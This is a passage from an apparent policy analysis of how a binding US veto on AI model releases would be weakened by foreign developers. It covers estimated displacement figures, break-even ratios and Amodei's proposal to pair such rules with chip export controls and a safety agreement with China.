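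Even a binding American law would not cover foreign developers. If American companies lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a veto covering all of them would cause at most 50% displacement in the one-year example, compared with 75% for a single company whose nearest rival is three months behind. The break-even ratio would fall from about 23 to between 5.6 and 11. Foreign developers could narrow the gap by studying American releases or buying the same chips. Amodei therefore wants the United States to combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, while seeking a safety agreement with China.
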